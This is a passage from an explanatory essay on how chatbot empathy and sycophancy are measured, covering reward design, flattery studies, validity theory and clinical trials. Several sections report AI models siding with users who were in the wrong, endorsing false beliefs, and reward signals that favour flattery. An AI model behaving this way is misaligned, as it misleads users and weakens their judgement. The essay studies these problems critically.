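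OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The toy example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary reward measures quality and gives the two replies 7 and 5, and developers add an approval reward that gives them 8 and 9. With equal weights, the totals are 15 and 14, so the better reply scores higher. If approval counts three times as much as quality, the totals are 7 + 24 = 31 and 5 + 27 = 32, so the worse reply scores higher. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely this matches what happened. The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory of past conversations, so the thumbs-up reward may not have been the main cause.

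OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good, which in effect lets its testers overrule users' approval. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which still relies on users' judgment but measures it later.

### Flattery from other stages of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that critics blame preference training too much. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks for sycophancy. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the benchmark that covers personal advice, scores had already risen from 41–53 per cent to 75–84 per cent in the previous stage, when the models learned from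 examples of good answers.

This is good evidence that developers can't remove sycophancy by fixing the ratings alone. But approval could still contribute to it through the examples of good answers used in training. According to OpenAI's account, its examples include replies written by existing models. If raters' approval shaped those models, a new model can learn the same habits from their replies without being trained on any ratings. Yang and colleagues also studied models with published training recipes, so their results don't show what happens when a company adds a reward for its own users' thumbs-up.

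### Uninvolved people as a yardstick

People are poor judges of whether a reply flatters them, because successful flattery seems like an accurate assessment. Someone with no stake in the conflict is better able to notice the flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used Reddit users' verdicts to measure sycophancy. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts where the community had decided that they were. On average, eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told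 the writer, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

The forum's verdict thus corrects users' approval, although both are forms of popular consensus among people without special training. Users report whether they liked a reply, while the forum's readers decide who behaved badly. Like the model, those readers see only the writer's side of the story. Writers presumably describe themselves favourably, so a verdict against them is more convincing.

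The 51 per cent is hard to interpret because the models in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had to choose between two verdicts, and a coin toss would have sided with the writer half the time. The human figure is 0 per cent only because the researchers selected posts where the human verdict went against the writer. Responses to 3,027 general requests for advice are better evidence that models lean towards the user. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models endorsed it far more often.

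The forum also has its own norms, which are largely American. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used crowd workers' judgements instead, but a community with different ideas about family duty might judge differently. In one test that depends less on any community's norms, Yang and colleagues gave a model the same conflict twice, told once by each side, and checked whether it absolved both narrators. If a chatbot tells one sister that she was cruelly excluded and tells the other that she was right not to invite her, we can see without a vote that it is adapting to its audience. Sometimes neither side is at fault, so the test is informative only over many conflicts.

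### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had found the writer in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the differences between the endorsing and critical replies on seven-point scales.

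| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Training a chatbot on these ratings would have favoured the replies that left people less willing to apologise.

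These experiments compare endorsement with condemnation. In the live chat, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Few counsellors would talk to a client like that, and participants may have preferred the endorsing chatbot because the other one was unfair. Nobody judged who had been in the wrong in the real conflicts, so someone who had behaved well and talked to the critical chatbot may have ended up wanting to apologise for nothing. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because they at least came with an outside verdict that an apology was due.

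Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes one that presents several perspectives without taking a side.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth unchanged. When users pushed back with wrong answers on a test of common falsehoods, the objective version was 81.9 per cent accurate, the unchanged version 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 each used one to improve their emails.

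Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though its instructions told it to stay respectful. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences, and neither task involved distress. Still, the results suggest that users mark down disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. In the toy formula, approval would rise with agreement only up to roughly the level of agreement that an ordinary chatbot already offers. Training on approval would then tend to keep a chatbot about as agreeable as it is now and penalise greater frankness.

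Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and some also read about the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but it influenced them just as much. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted a reply less when told an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much. So a lower rating doesn't mean that a reply had less influence.

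### Warmth without endorsement

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment suggests that warmth can be separated from flattery, so developers may not have to choose between kind chatbots and honest ones. The experiment varied a reply's tone independently of its verdict. The verdict caused the harm, while a friendly, informal tone had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends. GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts also suggest that the two can be separated. They were more soothing when it wrote as a friend or as a therapist, but only the friend's replies agreed more with the poster.

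Training a model to be warm may also make it agree with users' false beliefs more often. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the result and tested them on factual and medical questions. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, which is when a warm style is meant to help.

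Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any retraining would have increased errors as much. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models also did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge, so most of them hadn't become less capable in general.

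Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They also trained models on the original replies, with no change of tone, and these deteriorated about as much as the warm models or more. For example, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a test of common falsehoods fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either kind of training. They think the damage came from training on conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

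Each study has a control that the other lacks, and their results are hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which gives a model more opportunity to lose other skills. Their sycophancy test could barely detect harm from warm training, because the models agreed with the user more than 90 per cent of the time before and after every kind of training. The safest reading is that warm training can reduce accuracy but doesn't have to. When Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support and firm ones for users who were wrong, their Llama model became somewhat less sycophantic, though it still agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

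Part of the disagreement is about what counts as warmth. The warm style that Ibrahim and colleagues trained included validating language as well as empathy and informality. Such language can validate a feeling, as in "Finding out from photos must have really hurt," and the writer is entitled to that feeling whatever the sister intended. It can also validate a belief about the sister that may be false, as in "That was a cruel thing to do to you." A model trained on examples of both may not learn to tell them apart.

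Some measures of sycophancy blur the same distinction. The personal-advice benchmark that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy, along with indirect advice and acceptance of the user's assumptions. It would count the sentence about the photos as a sign of sycophancy, though a counsellor might well have written it. Training a model to score as low as possible on this benchmark would probably make it cold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only inappropriate agreement, but someone then has to decide which claims are valid, and the model often can't check claims about an absent sister.

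When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model felt cold and asked for the old one back. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5's manner warmer. Some of these users may have missed being flattered, and Yang and colleagues mention users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Others had lost a source of comfort, or a style that suited them, and had good reason to object. We can't tell these groups apart from their complaints, just as we can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user liked a reply's kindness or its flattery. But it would also be a mistake to ignore the complaints, because a person who finds a chatbot cold may stop talking to it before it says anything useful.

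### Whether experts and LLM judges can be won over

Experts have an advantage over users because the reply isn't about them. A counsellor reading someone else's conversation gains nothing from hearing that the user's sister was cruel. But a reply's style can still impress experts. Clinicians as well as lay people may give higher ratings to longer replies, and OpenAI's testers noticed the change in GPT-4o's tone more readily than its agreement with users. If endorsement is harder to notice than warmth, as the trained annotators' ratings of the Reddit replies suggest, an expert asked only for an overall rating could miss that a warm reply takes the user's side.

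A fair test would show clinicians some pairs of replies that give the same advice in different tones, and other pairs that have the same tone but endorse the user to different degrees. If tone affected the ratings more than endorsement did, clinicians' approval would have much the same weakness as users' approval.

An LLM judge's instructions can make it favour flattery, even though it has no self-image to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured replies that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

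For each of 20 values, the team then trained two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that rewarded the value and one with a rubric that rewarded its opposite. For all 20 values, the version rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately more often, by 2.95 percentage points on average and by 5.98 for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach flattery, but not how often this happens.

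Better instructions can also reduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The Claude 2 reward model then selected more truthful replies than it did without the exchange. For emotional support, a rubric that scores comfort and unsupported guesses separately would keep a judge from overlooking a guess because the reply is warm.

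## Which scores predict that people are helped?

Raters who score a model 4.5 out of 5 for empathy may be rewarding flattery. Even if they aren't, people could admire the model's replies and be no better off a month later. A developer who claims that the model is empathic because of its score is therefore relying on assumptions, and specialists in educational testing have worked out how to identify these and check them separately.

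### From a rating to a claim

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats any use of a test score as a chain of four inferences. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain the chain to people who test doctors and nurses in simulations. These testers' problem resembles the developer's, because they want to know how trainees will treat real patients but have watched them only in simulations.

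Imagine that three raters each scored the model's replies to the same 40 messages. The developer then has to make these inferences.

1. Scoring, from performance to score. A rater's 5 reflects how good the reply is, and not how long it is or whose side it takes.
2. Generalisation, from these scores to a general score. The average would still be about 4.5 with other raters and other messages of the same kind.
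3. Extrapolation, from the test to real situations. The model does as well with real users, who leave things out, change their minds and come back the next day.
4. Interpretation, from performance to the named ability. Doing well in those situations amounts to being empathic.

Cook and Hatala's version of the chain ends with a decision, such as whether to release the model to people in distress. They ask for stronger evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm.

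More data of the same kind can secure only the generalisation step. If every rater scores every reply,

squared standard error of the average = M/m + R/r + E/(m × r)

where m is the number of messages, r is the number of raters, and the capital letters are variances. M is how much the replies to different messages vary in quality, R is how much raters vary in strictness, and E is everything else. Take invented values of 0.36, 0.25 and 0.50. With 40 messages and three raters, the standard error is 0.31, so three different raters could easily have produced an average of 4.2. Ten times as many messages would reduce the error only to 0.29, while ten times as many raters would reduce it to 0.13. Neither would correct a mistake that all the raters share, such as taking flattery for empathy.

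Crowds are therefore strongest on generalisation, since a developer can always hire more raters. Experts are better at scoring when they have specific questions to answer, but panels are small and often disagree. Recipients have an advantage on extrapolation because their problems are real, though each reply has only one recipient. None of the three standards is enough for the last step, because someone still has to decide whether "empathic" means that a reply sounds understanding, makes the person feel understood or helps them.

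### Five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional associations, describes five kinds of evidence that can support such inferences.

Evidence from content is about whether the questions raters answer cover the ability being claimed. Experts cover it well when they base their criteria on research or clinical guidelines. A crowd rater who gives one overall score decides privately what to judge, and may never consider whether the model guessed at facts it didn't have.

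Evidence from response processes is about how raters choose their scores. Researchers can collect it by asking raters to think aloud or by interviewing them afterwards. Jafari and colleagues collected such evidence when they interviewed the psychiatrists and found that their priorities differed. Crowd raters may give credit for good intentions, and recipients may give high scores to be polite. Interviews could show how often each happens.

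Evidence from internal structure shows whether the parts of a score relate to each other as they should. If a form has separate questions about warmth and understanding, the answers should differ at least sometimes. On one of Kumar and colleagues' forms, the experts' answers to nine questions overlapped almost completely, so a developer can't tell which quality a score of 4.5 reflects.

A benchmark's correlations with other measures are also evidence of its validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic requirements to AI: tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. Two empathy benchmarks that correlate 0.8 with each other and 0.3 with a mathematics benchmark would meet both requirements. If all three correlate at 0.8, the empathy benchmarks may be measuring little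 besides general ability. Paech's EQ-Bench has this problem, because its scores closely follow those on a test of general knowledge. Correlations with people's later wellbeing are the most important evidence of this kind for a claim that a model helps people.

The last kind of evidence concerns the consequences of using the score. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Its results are reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treatment that often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring men already treated for the disease. Similarly, a crowd's ratings could be useful for checking how a reply comes across but harmful as a training target.

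According to the *Standards*, bad consequences count against an interpretation of a score only if they come from a fault in the score, such as leaving out part of the ability being measured or including something irrelevant. If training on crowd ratings makes a chatbot flattering, that suggests flattery was already raising the scores. This counts against the claim that the ratings measure good support, but it doesn't refute the claim that they predict what readers like.

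### What five emotional intelligence tests say about a model

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) evaluated six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, on five emotional intelligence tests designed for people. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people in the original studies of the tests.

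| Test | Task | Source of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | Choose the most effective of four actions for someone in difficulty | Experts' judgement | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) | Choose the emotion that fits a situation, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) | Identify two emotions in a longer story | Patterns of cues from theory and research | 67% | 85% |
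| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation | Choose two of four thoughts about a setback at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo, Management | Choose one of five responses to another person's emotion | Theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

None of these answer keys comes from a popular vote, but the models could still have done well by giving typical answers. People got 56 per cent right on average, and most items have four or five options, so the correct answer is probably also the most popular one on well over half the items. The models also tended to fail on the items that people found hard, with a correlation of 0.46 between human and model success rates across the 105 items.

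The models weren't simply choosing the kindest option. In one GECo Management item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. Each of the five options represents a different way of handling conflict, such as giving way, compromising or avoiding the issue. Each way is correct in four of the 20 items, so a model that always gave way would score 20 per cent.

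The models' lead was largest, at 30 percentage points, on the two GECo tests. It was smaller on the three tests whose full item lists are publicly available, which is some evidence that the models had not memorised the answers. But people taking the GECo tests have to say what they would think or do, not what would be best. In an example from the Regulation test, a boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project. Someone who admits that they would think "my boss is always unfair to me" loses marks. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test, because two of the four thoughts are always helpful, so people's average of 56 per cent is barely better than chance. People probably knew more about coping than this score suggests, and some may have been candid about how they react. A model has no such reactions of its own to report, so its 86 per cent measures knowledge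 of what psychologists recommend.

The human average may also be a little low. Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, who averaged 62 per cent.

In the same study, those adults also took new versions of the tests, written by ChatGPT-4. The new versions were as difficult as the originals overall, and people's scores on the two had an average correlation of 0.46. That is fairly high for such noisy tests. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates from 0 to 1 how consistently a test's items measure the same thing, was between 0.41 and 0.57 for four of the five originals. Writing a workable item and its answer takes more than recognising the right option, so this is additional evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge.

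### Whether a person's score and a machine's mean the same

People's test scores are related to how they behave. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions came across as warmer and more competent during conflicts at work. The connection makes sense, because someone who knows that a crying colleague needs to be heard has often learned it by listening to one, and so has practice as well as knowledge, and usually some concern for other people.

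A language model can learn the knowledge from textbooks and learn how to respond to users in a different stage of training, so it may not apply the knowledge when it talks with them. It could pick the right response to the crying colleague and then, in a real conversation, tell the colleague that the employer is heartless, because users had rewarded replies like that.

Schlegel and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a model can perform at its best in every interaction, whereas people often do worse in daily life than on a test because they get tired or have bad moods. The models' scores varied little from run to run, but repeating the same test under the same conditions is a weak check on consistency, since users argue, plead and leave out facts. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous than their tests, and that small changes to a prompt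 can disrupt a model's performance.

Validity evidence generally "does not 'travel' with an assessment tool", as *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* puts it. Researchers have to plan new checks even when they move a questionnaire from one group of patients to another, which is a much smaller change than moving a test from people to machines. *Developing a validity testing plan for a patient-reported outcome measure* organises these checks under the same five kinds of evidence.

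A model's rank on one test of managing other people's emotions may not carry over to another such test, let alone to conversations. The STEM and the GECo Management test both cover this skill, and their scores had correlations of 0.26 and 0.50 in two samples of people. The tests are so noisy that a correlation much above 0.5 is hardly possible, so they seem to measure something similar in people. Across the six models, the correlation is about 0.27. ChatGPT-o1 came first on the STEM and fourth on GECo Management, while ChatGPT-4 tied for last on the STEM and came second on GECo Management. Six models are far too few to establish anything, so these results are only a small reason for caution.

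Finding out which scores predict that people are helped would take perhaps 40 models, each with a test score and a measure of how its users fared. The models would have to differ in conversational ability for reasons other than general capability. Otherwise the tests would predict good conversation only because newer models are better at everything.

### Validity evidence for AI benchmarks

Developers of AI benchmarks often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, even though the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design better captured what users want. 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and fewer than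 one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

Most of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. A definition of empathy would be contested too. Bean and colleagues recommend giving a definition anyway, saying what it leaves out, and scoring the parts of a complex ability separately. A developer following this advice would replace a single score of 4.5 for empathy with separate scores for, say, reading the user's feelings, comforting them and avoiding unsupported guesses.

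The review's exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on contestable judgements. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52.

Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition, which uses numbers that students can handle without a calculator. A model's score on those problems is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with larger numbers. Similarly, emotional intelligence tests use situations in which one answer is clearly best, which leaves out messages like the one about the birthday dinner.

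### Trials that measured outcomes

Trials can show whether people who use a chatbot end up better off. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to join a waiting list or to use Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers had trained on examples of good therapeutic practice. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that people who used Therabot did better than those on the waiting list on all three kinds of symptom.

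Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Those percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and some would have improved anyway. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative, but it can't separate the effect of Therabot's particular replies from the effect of getting any attention at all. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with another treatment.

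Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* also reports that users said they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. Therabot thus earned high ratings from users and improved their symptoms, but this doesn't establish that the ratings predict the improvement. Everyone in the treated group used the same chatbot, so the trial could not compare replies that users liked more with replies they liked less.

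In a small trial, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*) assigned 147 people to an app that follows a recognised form of brief therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to no chatbot. After three weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the group with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy app and 0.44 with ChatGPT. A second depression scale and the measures of anxiety and wellbeing showed no significant effects.

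The therapy app didn't beat ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that expert design makes a chatbot more helpful. But with 44 people using the app and 60 using ChatGPT, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, almost as large as the benefit of having a chatbot at all. Kuta and colleagues also found that 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions, against 39 per cent of the app group. Their outcome measures didn't include ratings of the replies, so the trial can't show whether a crowd or a panel would have predicted the near tie.

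### Perceived empathy after four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing ratings against outcomes. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

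On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users. But participants chose how long to talk, so those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

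At the end, participants also answered questions about the chatbot, including two about its empathy. Those who thought it recognised and expressed concern about their negative feelings socialised more with other people. Those who thought it was affected by their emotions and shared them depended on it more, as did those who trusted it more. A single empathy score would have combined the two perceptions of empathy, although one accompanied a good outcome and the other a bad one.

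Fang and colleagues present these findings as ideas for further research. The associations were small, and the team reports only the significant ones among many possible pairs. Participants rated the chatbot and reported their outcomes at the same time, so becoming dependent on ChatGPT might have led someone to believe that it shared their feelings, rather than the belief leading to dependence.

The random assignment to text or voice allows another comparison. An automated classifier estimated how often ChatGPT's messages were empathic. The last two columns are regression coefficients comparing each voice with text, adjusted for time spent. Negative numbers mean less loneliness or dependence than with text.

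| Version | Empathic messages | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 47.4% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Engaging voice | 42.7% | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Neutral voice | 28.5% | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Text had the most empathic language and the worst outcomes. Between the two voices, users of the more empathic one were less dependent and almost equally lonely. The amount of empathic language therefore doesn't predict the outcomes in any simple way. Talking also differs from typing in many ways besides empathy, and the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

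None of these trials was designed to test whether crowd or expert scores predict how recipients fare weeks later. Cheng and colleagues compared recipients' ratings with effects on the recipients' judgement, but they measured both straight after the conversation.

### A study that could decide between the standards

A better study would have the recipients, a large crowd, a panel of experts and an LLM judge rate the same replies, and then follow the recipients. It might recruit people who are in a dispute with a friend or relative, measure how they are doing, and let each discuss the dispute with a chatbot. The recipients would rate the replies that evening. The other raters would score them separately, without knowing the outcomes.

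A month later and again after six months, the researchers would measure wellbeing, dependence on the chatbot and what people had decided to do. Some of these measures should come from sources other than the recipients' own questionnaires, because a person who gives generous marks to everything will rate both the reply and their life highly, which makes recipients' ratings look more predictive than they are. Records of chatbot use, or a friend's account of how the person is coping, would avoid this.

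The analysis would compare how much each score adds to a prediction of the outcomes. Suppose crowd and expert scores each have a correlation of 0.20 with later wellbeing, and a correlation of 0.50 with each other. The share of the variation in wellbeing that they predict together is

R² = (0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.053

The crowd's scores alone predict 4 per cent of the variance (0.20²), so the experts' scores add 1.3 percentage points. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90, the experts' would add only 0.2 points, and a developer could save the cost of the expert panel. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 1.3 points, the study would need about 560 people to complete it, fewer than Fang and colleagues had.

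A score could predict recovery even if the replies don't help, because a person who was going to recover anyway may also write a clearer message and receive a better reply. Measuring people's state beforehand reduces this problem, but randomisation solves it. The chatbot could write several replies to each message. Researchers would select the reply scored highest by a model trained on crowd ratings and the one scored highest by a model trained on expert ratings, then randomly choose which of the two the person receives. A third scoring model, trained on earlier recipients' ratings, could represent the recipient's standard, since recipients can't rate a reply before reading it.

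When the scoring models choose the same reply, the person's outcome can't show which standard is better. Suppose they choose different replies to 30 per cent of messages, and that the better choice then improves the outcome by 0.3 standard deviations. The average difference across everyone is only 0.09 standard deviations, so the trial would need more than 1,900 people in each group. Enrolling only people for whom the choices differed would reduce that to about 175. The trial would have to screen several messages for each person enrolled, but that is much cheaper than following people for six months.

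Such a trial couldn't safely cover every message, because no ethics committee should let researchers randomly assign a suicidal person a reply that clinicians consider dangerous. Experts would have to exclude such replies, so the trial couldn't test their judgement on those messages. The results would apply to ordinary distress, where crowds, experts and recipients disagree mostly about tone, advice and taking sides.

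### Choosing what counts as help

Critics can object that a study like this doesn't avoid the argument about standards, because someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure. Suppose people who receive the crowd's choice of reply feel better after a month, while those who receive the experts' are less dependent on the chatbot and more often reconciled with their relatives. A researcher who measures wellbeing will favour the crowd, and one who measures reconciliation will favour the experts. Reconciliation isn't always good, since some people are right to stay away from their families.

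The *Standards* describe a similar case, in which a school district uses a readiness test to keep low-scoring children out of kindergarten. The test may correctly predict which children would do badly there, yet those children might gain the most from going. Whether the policy is justified depends on what the district wants kindergarten to achieve, which more accurate predictions can't determine.

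The objection is correct, but it applies even more strongly to scoring without outcomes, because readers can't tell from a single rating how the rater weighed one outcome against another. If a study reports wellbeing, dependence and decisions separately, readers can apply their own weights. If the replies chosen under one standard do worse on every outcome, the weights don't matter, and people who disagree about families can still agree to reject that standard.

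When the outcomes conflict, it is probably best to ask participants what they want before they talk to the chatbot. One person may want to feel less angry, another to reconcile with a sister, and a third to find the courage to leave. The researchers could then measure how far each person got towards their goal. Because people choose the goal in advance, a flattering reply can't have influenced their choice.

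Judging help by whether people reach their own goals doesn't work when the goal is part of the trouble, as with a person who wants to die. Most societies allow clinicians to overrule such a wish in an emergency. The measure also leaves out other people who are affected but never agreed to take part. If a writer wants to cut off a sister and the chatbot helps, that counts as a success, although nobody has asked the sister. Researchers could ask her, with the writer's permission, but they would still have to decide how much her answer should count.
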